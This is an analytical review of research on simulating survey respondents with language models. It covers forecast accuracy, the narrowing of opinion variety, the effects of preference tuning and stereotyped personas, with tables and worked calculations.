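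The study's chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that the simulated respondents also made some answers look nearly universal. This error can be politically serious even when the simulation gets the majority right. If 80 percent of people support a measure and the simulation gives 98 percent, a government will correctly expect a majority but be unprepared for opposition from a fifth of the country.

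Pew and Verasight disagree about how simulations change the differences between groups. In Pew's study the twins exaggerated those differences, whereas THESEUS shrank the gap between the parties. Both may be right, because the effect can vary by topic. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) tested three leading models against ten surveys from the United States and Canada on seven topics, including health, crime, employment and politics. The models compressed the differences between groups on some topics and exaggerated them on others, and they rarely reproduced which groups differed most. Different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question. An analyst therefore can't apply a standard correction, such as widening every gap by a fifth.

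In Ratto's most damaging result, the models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than assigning every group the survey's overall average. Suppose 55 percent of men and 65 percent of women support a policy. Assuming 60 percent for both is off by 5 points for each group. A model that gives 45 percent for men and 75 percent for women is right that women are more supportive, but it is off by 10 points for each group.

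That baseline uses real survey data, which an analyst won't have for a new question, so it is a demanding test of the models' overall accuracy. It is still a fair test of whether personas add useful information about groups, and the personas added none. The models were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. On some questions, their answers showed none of the real differences in people's reported access to services. This is a particular problem for social policy, because the people a simulation describes worst are often the ones a programme is meant to reach.

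### A forecast of the 2026 Senate elections

For its sixth report, Verasight ran an out-of-sample test on 14 competitive US Senate elections.

Verasight began with a post-stratification frame, a table that divides the population into cells by combinations of traits and records how many people belong in each. The frame had 21 million cells. Verasight adjusted it to fit the results of the 2024 election and Pew's 2026 figures on party identification, then drew 1,000 personas for each state. GPT-6-sol, a leading OpenAI model, estimated the probability that each persona would vote for each candidate, and Verasight used these probabilities to forecast each state's result. It froze the forecasts five weeks before Election Day. After the election, it compared the frozen forecasts and polling averages from the same day with preliminary returns published by The New York Times.

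| | Simulation | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error in the margin (points) | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Average lean towards Republicans (points) | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Error remaining without that lean (points) | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| Winners called, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

Root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared error, so it gives large misses extra weight. The errors here are in the margin, the gap between the two main candidates. If a forecast gives a candidate 48 percent when the true figure is 52, the share is off by 4 points but the margin is off by 8. The simulation's error of 8.3 corresponds to about 4 points in each candidate's share, close to the error Verasight found earlier in simulations of Trump approval.

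The third row follows from the first two, because the squared root-mean-square error equals the square of the average error plus the variance around that average. For the simulation, √(8.3² − 5.7²) is 6.0, and for the polls, √(6.4² − 3.8²) is 5.1. Removing the average error reduces the polls' advantage from 1.9 points to 0.9. The simulation was therefore only slightly worse at estimating how the states differed, and about half of its disadvantage came from misjudging national opinion by more than the polls did.

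The frame may be partly responsible. Fitting it to the 2024 results ties the simulated electorate to how people voted last time, while a poll can find people who have since changed their minds. The errors are consistent with this explanation. Compared with a CNN poll of voters, the simulation got the direction of most demographic divides right, with a correlation of 0.79, but understated their size. It was least accurate for young voters, independents who lean to neither party, and people who had not voted in 2024. Past vote and party reveal little or nothing about how people in these groups will vote. In the earlier study by Argyle and colleagues, GPT-3 also predicted independents' votes poorly.

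The 14 elections also can't count as 14 separate tests, because they took place on the same day in the same national climate and both forecasts leaned in the same direction. A difference of one correctly called winner could easily be luck. The result doesn't support the claim that simulations have overtaken polls, but it doesn't show how large the polls' advantage would be in another year.

A company that specialises in simulation might also build a better system than Verasight's, and it could show this by publishing forecasts before an election, as Verasight did. The Verasight project also generated answers to several questions in the 2026 Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey, before its results were published. Comparing those answers with the results should provide more evidence by testing the method on something other than vote choice.

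### Polls make errors too

The polls also did badly, missing by 6.4 points and calling the wrong winner in four of 14 races. If a simulation costs far less and does only slightly worse, many users will reasonably accept the difference.

Some of the polls' error comes from predicting turnout and from later events, rather than from measuring opinion. Dimock (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, argues that surveys capture attitudes and candidate preferences fairly well, but that it is hard to predict from them who will vote. People are poor judges of their own future behaviour and tend to report what they hope to do. The problem is worse in midterm elections, when turnout is often lower. A forecast made five weeks before an election also can't account for anything that happens in those weeks.

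Simulated samples face both difficulties too, so elections make polls and simulations look more similar than they would on a question about opinion. When a government wants to know whether people support a new tax, it doesn't have to guess who will turn out. A random sample of 1,500 people would have a margin of error of about 2.5 points, though real polls do somewhat worse because their samples are not perfectly random. THESEUS missed by up to 12.8 points on such questions, so a poll's advantage could be much larger on them than it was in the Senate races.

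Human polls also have a growing problem with fake respondents. Pew Research Center gives the example of someone who earns $30,000 a month by running five AI accounts, each taking 200 surveys a day at $1 apiece. This works on opt-in panels, which anyone can join. Pew selects participants for its own panel at random and gives each one a single account, so the same person could earn about $22 there. Dimock notes that fake respondents particularly distort estimates for Hispanic adults and young people.

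This weakens the case for cheap polls, but it also makes simulations harder to validate. If bots filled in part of the "human" survey, a simulation may match it partly because language models wrote answers in both. Researchers therefore need to compare simulations with a survey that excludes bots, which is usually expensive.

Independent academics who were not selling polls have found evidence for the method. *AI-generated survey data* lists a 2024 study by Sun and colleagues in which GPT-3.5, given only the demographic make-up of groups, approximated their answers to a 2020 election survey, although it failed on some subgroups and on sensitive topics. As the previous section described, Chen and colleagues found that models could state the distribution of American attitudes closely, and twins based on long interviews predicted individuals far better than demographic personas did. But these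 successes depended on well-studied populations, on asking directly for percentages, or on extensive information from the people being simulated.

The case for simulation is better where no good poll exists. Dimock observes that some American states and localities have no reliable data because high-quality polling has become so expensive. A campaign there has to compare a simulation with its alternatives, such as the last election result adjusted for national polls. Verasight's frame contained both the 2024 results and current party identification, so some of the simulation's accuracy probably came from those figures and did not require a language model. A buyer needs to know how much better a simulated poll does than that kind of simple adjustment.

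### Why new questions matter most for policy

Simulation is most valuable for questions that pollsters haven't asked recently, and these resemble the ones on which Verasight found the largest errors. For example, a government might need a simulation to find out how people would react to fuel rationing during a naval blockade, because nobody has polled that recently and the government may not want to reveal the plan by asking. It doesn't need one to find out how popular its leader is, since pollsters publish that figure constantly.

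*Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) offers the explanation that a language model is likely to respond differently from people to material unlike its training text. Earlier research had found that models rated moral scenarios much as people did. To test their explanation, Schröder and colleagues changed the wording of 30 of those scenarios slightly and compared new ratings from people and models. The match became significantly worse, though the size of the drop varied by model.

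Small changes in wording can greatly change meaning. "She lied to protect a friend" and "she lied to protect a fraud" differ by one word, and most people would judge them differently. A model that has seen many sentences like the first may judge the second too similarly. Similarly, a proposal to ration fuel for six weeks looks much like a proposal to ration it indefinitely, and a model asked about one could predict the public's familiar response to the other. The experiment shows that a model that scores well on published material may score worse when that material is changed even modestly, but it used moral scenarios, so it doesn't show how often this happens with policy questions.

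Suppose a simulation estimates that 56 percent of people would support rationing. If its error is about 2 points, as it was for THESEUS on Trump approval, real support is between 54 and 58 percent, and the government can count on a majority. If its error is 12.8 points, the worst case in Verasight's study, real support could be anywhere from 43 to 69 percent. Even the study's overall error of 6.6 points would put the lower end at 49 percent, so the government could not tell whether most people were in favour.

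In a human poll on rationing, many respondents would not have thought about the subject, and their answers might change once the shortages began. But they could say that they don't know. If 30 percent did so, the government would learn that opinion was still unformed and that a public campaign by either side could shift it. The best model in Verasight's first report almost never gave that answer. A simulation that also rarely gave it would make unformed opinion look settled.

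Schröder and colleagues advise researchers to check whether models' answers match people's in each experiment. This requires asking people the new question, which removes much of the saving. A ministry could survey a few hundred people about the main proposal and, if the simulation matched them, use it to explore variations such as a longer period of rationing or an exemption for farmers. The rewording experiment suggests that even this is risky, so the ministry would need to test at least some of the variations on people too.

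## Why do simulated people answer too much alike?

A simulated survey can leave out much of the disagreement among real people. In a 2024 study by Bisbee and colleagues, ChatGPT's average rating of every social group fell within one standard deviation of the average in the American National Election Studies, but its individual ratings varied too little. For example, the gap between how warmly partisans feel towards their own party and towards the other had a standard deviation of 31.4 points among people and 16.1 in the simulation.

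This narrowing, or homogenisation, misleads researchers who use simulated data to plan studies. Bisbee and colleagues calculated how many people a survey would need to detect a change in the partisan gap since 2012. The answer was 33 based on the simulated data and nearly ten times as many based on the human data, partly because the simulation also overstated the change. The simulation distorted relationships between traits and opinions too. Of the estimates of these relationships, 48 percent differed significantly from the human ones, and 32 percent of those, or about 15 percent of all the estimates, had the opposite sign.

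### Opinions that fit together too neatly

Simulated people are also too consistent from one question to the next. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 questions about attitudes. A single score, much like a left–right score for someone's politics, captured substantially more of the variation in the simulated answers than in real people's. The models also missed weaker patterns in people's answers that did not follow this score.

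When Barrie and Cerina removed the part of each answer that the persona's traits explained, the correlations between opinions weakened far more in the simulations than among people. The same few words in the prompt were driving many of the simulated answers. A simulated retiree from a rural county gives the expected answer on guns, taxes and immigration, while a real one often gives an unexpected answer on at least one of them.

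Political scientists have long known that most people's opinions are only loosely consistent with one another. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites Philip Converse, who argued in 1964 that consistent ideologies are concentrated among the politically engaged. Engaged people probably write much of the political text that models learn from, which may be one reason the simulated public resembles them.

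Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, put a number on the excess consistency. They built a simulated counterpart for each of 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey and compared the answers to 15 questions. Their measure, the participation ratio, estimates how many independent dimensions the answers contain:

PR = (Σ λ)² / Σ λ²

Each λ is the variance of one of 15 uncorrelated scores that together reproduce all the answers. The ratio would be 15 if answers to different questions were unrelated, and 1 if a single opinion determined every answer. It was 9.7 for people, 5.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.3 for GPT-5-mini.

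### Randomness is not variety

Giving one person a 30 percent chance of holding a view is different from describing a population in which 30 percent of people hold it. Suppose three in ten farmers oppose every form of fuel rationing, the rest accept any form, and a ministry asks about five schemes. Thirty percent of real farmers reject all five. A model that answers each question independently, with a 30 percent chance of "no", matches the share of farmers who reject each scheme. But only 0.3⁵ of its simulated farmers, about one in 400, reject all five.

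In practice models rarely produce even that much randomness. When Suchecki and Florès ran the same personas repeatedly, the variation between runs was only 12 percent of the variation that the persona leaves unexplained among real people. Raising the temperature adds little variation. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) compared the most likely answers of a model given extra training on the World Values Survey with random draws from the same model at a temperature of 1. Only 3.7 percent of answers changed, and the spread rose from 0.50 to 0.51 of the human standard deviation.

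Even when simulated people's answers vary, the variation may not correspond to different kinds of people. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (2024) looked within simulated populations for groups whose members shared a concept that the rest of the population did not. Changing the prompt or the temperature made individual answers differ, but rarely produced such groups.

### What tuning does to the spread

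Preference tuning should narrow a model's answers even if it works exactly as intended. A common form of it rewards answers that raters like and penalises the model for moving too far from its original probabilities. The best solution multiplies each answer's original probability p(a) by a factor that grows with its reward r(a):

p′(a) ∝ p(a) · exp(r(a)/β)

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model starts with 60 percent "agree" and 40 percent "disagree", raters score "agree" only one point higher, and β is 0.5. Tuning multiplies the odds of "agree" by e², or about 7.4, which raises its probability to 92 percent and cuts that of "disagree" to 8 percent.

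*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of tuning on questions from 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and gambles. Each model's score measures how much closer it came to the human distribution than an even split across the answers would. A perfect match scores 100 and the even split scores 0. Across 13 pairs of models, tuning raised scores by as much as 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed. The gain shrank steadily as people disagreed more, and tuning lowered scores on the most divided questions.

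Tuning still helped on balance. Hu and colleagues estimate that it added 6.5 points directly, probably because tuned models follow instructions better, and subtracted 1.7 points by narrowing the answers. However, they used probabilities from base models and written percentages from tuned ones, so some of the difference could come from the method.

Ziaei's study shows more precisely where the loss occurs. The developers of the Tulu 3 models released a version from each stage of training, and Ziaei had these versions answer as people from twelve countries. The table also includes the version with extra training on survey answers.

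| Version of the model | Exact answers (%) | Spread (people = 1) | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50.3 | 1.22 | 0.52 |
| After training on example answers | 51.2 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| After preference tuning | 49.7 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| After extra training on survey answers | 57.9 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Half of the spread vanished when the model learned to imitate example replies, before preference tuning began. Preference tuning then restored a little. This result comes from one family of models, and other research that Suchecki and Florès cite found that preference tuning left answers less diverse than they were after the imitation stage. Evidently both stages can narrow answers, so preference tuning is not the only cause.

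Removing part of the tuning afterwards has no consistent effect either. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) used a technique that strips out safety training. The variance of one model's answers rose from 0.85 to 0.90 of human variance, while another's fell from 0.67 to 0.45.

### The "correct" answer

The narrowing is most extreme on questions with one socially acceptable answer. The World Values Survey asks whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Ziaei's survey-trained model answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents in eleven countries, and so did GPT-4o. Most real respondents also answer 1, but the average in Kenya was 3.44, with a standard deviation of 2.95. A government that used the simulation to plan a campaign against domestic violence would wrongly conclude that everyone already thinks it is never justifiable.

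Hu and colleagues found a similar problem with questionnaires about manipulativeness and belief in conspiracies. Even the best models often predicted people's answers less accurately than assuming an even split would. Developers train models not to express such views, which is desirable in an assistant but makes the models seriously misrepresent a public in which some people hold them. Answering alike does no harm when people nearly all agree. On one such question in Ziaei's test, every model got close to 90 percent of the answers right.

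### What a short persona leaves out

Even a perfect model's answers would vary somewhat less than people's. Suchecki and Florès found that the facts in their personas, which included country and personal values, explained only 19 percent of the variance in people's answers. The rest came from facts the personas left out and some inconsistency in how people answer surveys. If a perfect model gave each persona the average answer of people like it, the standard deviation of its answers would therefore be √0.19, or about 0.44, times the human one.

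Ordinary statistical methods also produce answers that are too much alike. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* compared language models with a random forest, a standard prediction method that has no preference tuning and doesn't treat any answer as the correct one. The random forest's predictions had 0.72 times the variance of the human answers, within the language models' range of 0.67 to 0.85.

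But missing information can't fully explain why the answers are too similar. In Ziaei's study, the best possible single guess for each persona would have kept about 0.31 of the human spread on average. The survey-trained model kept 0.87 in Britain and 0.11 in Nigeria, so for Nigerians it lost differences that the personas contained.

Models also give the persona too much weight. In Suchecki and Florès's data, differences between Gemini's personas produced variation equal to 62 percent of the total human variance, about three times the 19 percent found among people. Gemini's overall variance was roughly nine tenths of the human figure, so a check on spread alone would not have revealed the problem. Most of Gemini's variation was between profiles, with very little among simulated people who shared a profile. The gap remains after allowing for inconsistent human answers. Even if half of the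 human variance were noise, the persona would explain only about 38 percent of the rest, compared with 70 percent of the variance in Gemini's answers.

Adding more traits to the prompt does not reliably solve the problem. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) tested personas with several attributes on more than 70,000 American survey answers and found no clear overall improvement. The kind of detail seems to matter more than the amount. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of attitudes to retirement, found that simulated people varied more on all four scales when each was built from a real person's earlier survey answers than when each was built from seven demographic facts.

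### Would several models disagree more?

Putting the same question to models from several companies adds less variety than an analyst might expect, because the models learn from overlapping text and their developers tune them in similar ways. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers to each of a set of open-ended requests from each of 25 models. The 50 most similar answers to each request came from about eight different models on average.

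Researchers disagree about how much of this similarity is excessive. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) points out that any two replies to the same request will have a lot in common. Between 20 and 32 percent of pairs of replies that expressed different ideas still passed the original study's threshold for convergence. Pairs in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so some of the convergence may be real, but the paper leaves the question open. It also found that prompting for variety reliably increased it.

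*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) made a fairer comparison, between different models and different people, in several languages. It found that most pairs of models gave more similar answers than pairs of people did. Answers from different models still varied more than repeated answers from one model, with an average similarity of 0.75 compared with 0.86. Five models are therefore better than five runs of one, but an analyst shouldn't treat them as five independent opinions when judging how confident a forecast should be. None of these studies isolates shared training text as the cause.

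### Do more capable models vary more?

More capable models are better at describing human variety, but there is little sign that they reproduce more of it when they answer as one person at a time. In SimBench, larger models generally scored higher, and among eight models that Hu and colleagues compared on other tests, SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with scores on a test of advanced knowledge. The best of all 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, though it dates from early 2025 and its successors may well score higher. Extra reasoning before answering made almost no difference. But the tuned models in SimBench gave their answers as percentages, so their scores are little guide to how much simulated individuals would differ.

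When Ziaei asked models for individual answers, GPT-4o's had 0.58 times the spread of the human answers, Claude Opus 4's had 0.60 and the newer GPT-5.4-mini's had 0.65. Gemini 2.5 Pro's had 0.87, but much of the extra spread was error. The model matched only 43 percent of the human answers, while always choosing the most common answer would have matched 53 percent.

A related problem appears in games, where people differ in how many steps ahead they think. In a beauty contest game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. Someone who expects others to guess at random, averaging 50, picks 33. Someone who expects others to reason that way picks 22, and so on towards zero. Human guesses spread across several of these levels of reasoning and average about 37.

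In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) ran six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model through this game. Each size concentrated on one or two numbers, and a higher temperature only spread the answers around them. The largest model picked 44.44 at every temperature. Larger models had otherwise tended to pick lower numbers, so that result doesn't fit Teo's account that larger models reason more deeply.

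Teo also used a ten-round game in which four players decide how much to put into a shared pot. The group gains if everyone contributes, but each player does better by holding back. People's contributions fell by about 0.9 tokens per round, while those of models of every size rose slightly on average. Teo concludes that a model's level of reasoning is suited to the type of game but stays fixed during play, whereas people revise their expectations of each other.

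These were small models from 2024, and Teo cites work in which stronger ones do stop cooperating in a final round. But greater skill at a game can also move a model further from ordinary players. In another study that Teo cites, leading models guessed around 18 in the beauty contest, about half the human average.

Combining models of different sizes with different settings and prompts raised the spread of Teo's simulated players from 0.109 to 0.179, close to the 0.200 for people. It did this by making the players differ from each other, which a higher temperature cannot do. But a modeller can choose a mixture that produces the right spread without including the right kinds of player.

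### Asking for the whole distribution

The simplest fix is to ask the model for percentages, as in the direct forecasts described earlier, and then have ordinary software draw simulated farmers in those proportions.

*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared three ways of getting a distribution of answers from a model. Even when models were told a coin's exact bias and asked for a flip, their probabilities for heads and tails were badly off. On real survey questions, GPT-4's answer probabilities had a total variation distance of 0.55 from the human distribution, worse than the 0.36 of an even split. The distance fell to 0.28 when GPT-4 wrote a list of 30 sample answers, and to 0.23 when it stated percentages.

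When models state percentages for each answer, they can make the opposite error and spread opinion too evenly. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) measured this spread as entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when the answers split evenly. Human answers to the World Values Survey averaged 0.77. The models' stated percentages scored 0.83 to 0.87, slightly too even, while their answer probabilities scored only 0.17 to 0.51. For one model with almost no Mongolian text in its training, Mongolia was the second-best match among 66 countries and regions, because Mongolian opinion happens to be nearly evenly split. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* also found that simulated distributions gave too much weight to options that few security experts chose.

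A model's stated percentages also don't reliably predict how it will answer as an individual. On 37 percent of questions, the answer with the highest stated percentage was not the one the models were most likely to give. Liu and colleagues blend the two distributions so that they agree more often, but the result is further from human opinion (a distance of 34 percent, up from 29) and so less useful for polling.

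The main weakness of drawing answers from stated percentages is that it treats each question separately, so a simulated farmer who opposes rationing would be no more likely than any other to oppose a curfew. This may still be no worse than the alternative. Suchecki and Florès cite a study of two American surveys in which all six language models covered the range of real people's answer combinations less well than independent draws from the human percentages. But those draws used real survey results, which an analyst facing a new question won't have.

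### Untuned models and survey training

Base models keep the variety that tuning removes. In Ziaei's test, the base model had the smallest average distance from the human distributions of any model, and it showed no gap between Western and other countries. But its answers were too spread out and often didn't fit the persona. On SimBench, the best base model scored only 15.9. Base models are most useful on questions that divide people, but companies rarely offer the base versions of their strongest models.

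Ziaei also tried a compromise, replacing 5 percent of the survey-trained model's answers with those of a smaller model that had no survey training. The spread rose from 0.51 to 0.62, and accuracy fell by about one point. For Nigeria, the spread rose from 0.13 to only 0.36. Some of the added spread is probably noise, since the smaller model was right just 39 percent of the time.

Further training on real surveys can help or hurt, depending on what the models are trained to match. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) trained models to reproduce the percentage of each group that gave each answer. The Wasserstein distance between the models' distributions and the human ones was 32 to 46 percent smaller than with the best alternatives. Ziaei trained on individual answers instead, and accuracy rose by eight points while the spread shrank from 0.64 to 0.50, as the table shows.

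In one of Ziaei's experiments, a reward based on human answers made a smaller model's answers more alike. The model received credit for each answer in proportion to how many people in the relevant country had chosen it. If 60 percent of people agree with a statement, a model that always says "agree" averages 0.60 per answer, while one that copies the human split averages 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52. Training therefore favours giving the most common answer every time, and the spread of the model's answers fell from 0.73 to 0.21.

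### Training on human choices

The most ambitious remedy is to train a model on choices people have made. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built Centaur from the openly available model Llama 3.1. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, including more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 participants, and trained Centaur to predict only the words that recorded a choice. For participants who were not in the training data, Centaur assigned a typical probability of about 64 percent to the choice they made, compared with 56 percent for Llama.

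Binz and colleagues then let Centaur play on its own, feeding its choices back into the prompt. In a task where players choose repeatedly between two options with uncertain rewards, its scores had a standard deviation of 2.89, close to the 2.90 for people. In another task, people repeat whatever was rewarded, plan ahead, or mix the two, and Centaur's runs included all three. The model therefore reproduced different kinds of player, which raising the temperature had failed to do in Teo's games.

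Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, dispute that Centaur can stand in for participants. They point out that predicting the next choice is much easier than producing a realistic series of choices. Suppose one of two options pays off more often, and the two swap halfway through the experiment. A program that always repeats the player's last choice will predict nearly every move correctly, but it will never switch when it plays on its own. Some of Centaur's runs failed this way. In the two-option task that Binz and colleagues had used, people explore more when they have more choices left to make, but Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not. The two teams disagree about this task, so a similar spread of scores is not enough to show that the behaviour behind it is human.

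Centaur's training also carried over only partly to other questions. It scored 8.5 on SimBench, better than the Llama base model but well below the 16.6 of Llama's ordinary tuned version. Its advantage was on questions that divided people, where it preserved the disagreement that ordinary tuning removes.

Centaur can still be useful for developing theories to test on people. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) had an automated system propose psychological theories and compare them on Centaur's simulated choices. The resulting theories predicted real people's choices better than the established theories the system started from, probably because the experiments resembled those in Centaur's training data. The paper recommends switching to human participants when an experiment departs from that data or when the competing theories no longer make clearly different predictions.

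## Why do personas turn into caricatures?

GPT-4 kept to the subject when it wrote about computers and electronics as "a person", but turned to identity and LGBTQ+ activism when it wrote as "a nonbinary person". Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, call this kind of response a caricature because it exaggerates what sets the group apart and neglects the question. A persona that determines too much of each answer (see the previous section) does more harm if it also pushes the answers towards a stereotype.

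### Measuring caricature

Cheng and colleagues use two tests, and neither needs any human answers.

The first test, individuation, checks whether a program can tell a persona's responses from default ones. For each topic, GPT-4 wrote 100 responses as the persona and 100 default responses as "a person". Software turned each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A classifier trained on 80 percent of the responses then labelled each of the rest as persona or default. An accuracy of 0.5, no better than chance, means the persona made no recognisable difference and so can't be a caricature.

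A high score is not a fault in itself, because real groups do differ. The second test, exaggeration, therefore compares the response with what the model writes for the same persona when it has no topic at all. Cheng and colleagues find the words that are significantly more common in this topic-free text than in the default text about the topic, and the words for which the reverse is true. They average the embeddings of each set and subtract the topic average from the persona average, which gives an axis running from the topic to the persona. The score depends on s, the average cosine similarity between a set of responses and this axis, which is higher the more closely the responses point towards the persona:

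E = [s(persona on topic) − s(person on topic)] / [s(persona, no topic) − s(person on topic)]

Suppose s is −0.2 for a default person writing about health, 0.4 for a conservative given no topic, and 0.1 for a conservative writing about health. The score is 0.3 / 0.6, or 0.5, so the conservative's posts about health are halfway between the default person's posts about health and generic "conservative" text.

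In simulated forum posts, the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest exaggeration scores, while "man" and "woman" had low ones. Broad, uncontroversial topics such as health or relationships produced more caricature than specific ones, probably because they give the model little to write about except the persona. In simulated interviews, the classifier was right more than 95 percent of the time for every persona, because the answers varied so little that small differences were easy to detect. Homogenisation therefore makes this test less informative.

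The method's main weakness is that it compares a model's text only with other text from the same model. Real Hispanic respondents may often mention their background when they discuss a topic, so the score can't show whether a simulated respondent does so too much. The method also misses some stereotypes. When GPT-4 simulated a woman with no topic given, the persona praised her new vacuum cleaner, yet it scored low for caricature. Researchers have continued to use the method, and *Shachi* (2025), a framework for building simulated societies, includes both scores.

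### Describing a group from the outside

Researchers need answers from both a group's members and outsiders to find out whose view of the group a model reproduces. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, collected both kinds of answers from 3,200 participants in the United States, covering 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. For example, Black participants answered as themselves, and White participants answered as they thought a Black person would. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, then gave 100 answers to each question for each identity.

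One open-ended question asked what it is like to belong to the group in America today, and others asked about political issues on which the groups differ most. Wang and colleagues used six measures to check whether each of the four models' answers were closer to the members' answers or to the outsiders' imitations. On the first question, the models were significantly closer to the outsiders in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for nonbinary people. On the political questions, the problem largely disappeared for White people but remained for the other two groups, and it also affected women and Generation Z.

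Wang and colleagues attribute these caricatures to how people write online. Authors rarely state their own identity, so text containing a phrase like "a blind person" is often written by someone who isn't blind. White people, for example, seldom mention that they are white, but other people do. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it answered that it could not see the crowds at the border. A sighted person might imagine that blindness shapes views on immigration this way.

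The second harm was flattening. On nearly every measure, the models' answers varied less than those of the group's members. When Wang and colleagues sorted the answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 typically covered only three. Its nonbinary personas often complained that people ignored their pronouns, whereas human participants described more complicated experiences, including using both "he" and "they".

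The flattening is more likely to come from the training that models receive after learning to predict text than from text prediction itself. Wang and colleagues attribute it to text prediction, which rewards a model for producing the likeliest text, but this training also penalises a model for overstating how common an answer is. If 60 percent of a group agrees with something, the average penalty, −ln(p), is 0.67 for a model that gives "agree" a probability of 60 percent and 0.98 for one that gives it 90 percent. The base model in Ziaei's study, which had only this kind of training, gave answers that varied more than people's. All four models that Wang and colleagues tested had been through further training. One of them had learned from example replies with the moralising ones removed, and its answers were still flat, so training in caution can't be the whole explanation.

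These findings matter most when identity is central to the question. When models judged whether a message was offensive, Wang and colleagues found no sign that they followed outsiders' views, because answers differed little between groups.

### Inference, memory or stereotype?

A model could predict someone's opinion by reasoning from all their circumstances, by recalling published polls, or by applying a stereotype. Shor and colleagues tried to distinguish these methods using 30 policy questions from the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, which had more than 17,000 respondents. Their January 2026 draft describes 18 models, though its tables list about 30. The most accurate, Claude 3 Haiku, predicted 72 percent of individual answers correctly and made 35 percent fewer errors than always guessing the majority opinion would.

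Shor and colleagues estimated how strongly each trait predicted opinion in both the real and the simulated answers. The models relied heavily on party, and there was much less evidence that they used other traits accurately. Party is a sensible basis for a guess, but the models exaggerated its effect. When each person was placed on a single left–right scale based on their answers, nearly every model put the two parties further apart than they really were. Larger models exaggerated more than small ones, and in the typical large model the gap was more than three times too wide.

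Every model was also less accurate for Republicans than for Democrats. The draft gives a detailed breakdown for GPT-3.5 Turbo:

| Group | People surveyed | Average error (points) | Questions with the right majority (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17,673 | 10.3 | 80 |
| White Democrats | 4,652 | 16.5 | 90 |
| Black Democrats | 1,682 | 20.8 | 90 |
| White Republicans | 4,156 | 29.0 | 83 |
| Black Republicans | 121 | 26.9 | 50 |

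Shor and colleagues conclude that models do much worse for rare groups such as Black Republicans. The table supports this only in part. The average error for Black Republicans was slightly smaller than for White Republicans, but the simulation got the majority position wrong on half of the questions. This may be because Black Republicans are more evenly divided, so an error of the same size more often turns a minority into a majority. The human figures are also imprecise because they come from only 121 people.

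The study provides good evidence of stereotyping but can't rule out memorization. Shor and colleagues chose a 2021 survey so that every model's training data would extend at least that far, which means the models may have seen its published results.

Even the order of the facts in a persona changed the model's answers. Across 100 runs, GPT-3.5 Turbo received the same facts about 200 people in different orders, and support for one abortion policy ranged from 21 to 41 percent. The smallest range on any question was about 6 points.

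### Are group differences exaggerated or compressed?

Shor and colleagues' results agree with Smith's, in which simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between groups. However, Verasight's THESEUS simulation and Senate forecast compressed those differences.

Ratto found that the subject of the question can change the direction of the error even when the method stays the same. The models exaggerated some differences by education, sex and race but erased differences in reported access to services. One conjecture is that models exaggerate divides that people often write about and miss those that mostly show up in daily life.

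A simulation has little room to exaggerate the gap between parties that already disagree sharply. If 95 percent of one party and 5 percent of the other approve of the president, the gap is 90 points, so a simulation can overstate it by at most 10 points but can understate it by much more. If the parties differ by only 4 points on a housing policy, a model that relies on party stereotypes will probably overstate the gap. Many of the 16 questions put to THESEUS concerned Donald Trump or his policies, which made it more likely that the simulated gaps would be too small.

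The answer format may also affect how far apart simulated groups appear. Suppose a model correctly estimates that 65 percent of Republicans and 35 percent of Democrats support a policy. If it must give one answer per persona and always picks the likelier one, every simulated Republican supports the policy and every simulated Democrat opposes it, so a gap of 30 points becomes 100. If it gives probabilities instead and cautiously moves each one halfway towards 50 percent, the gap shrinks to 15 points. Both Verasight simulations that compressed differences used probabilities. In the company's first study, the model had to give a single answer, and it exaggerated support for both sides of a question about housing rules.

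THESEUS also had a problem with the profiles it gave the language model. Its simulated people came from census records, which don't include political views, so Verasight trained separate statistical models to predict each person's party, ideology and 2024 vote from demographics and location. Unless something else links these predictions, they will often conflict. In a neighbourhood split evenly between the parties, drawing party and past vote separately would make half of the simulated Republicans Kamala Harris voters. Even if a language model responded sensibly to such profiles, its answers could make Republicans look far too moderate.

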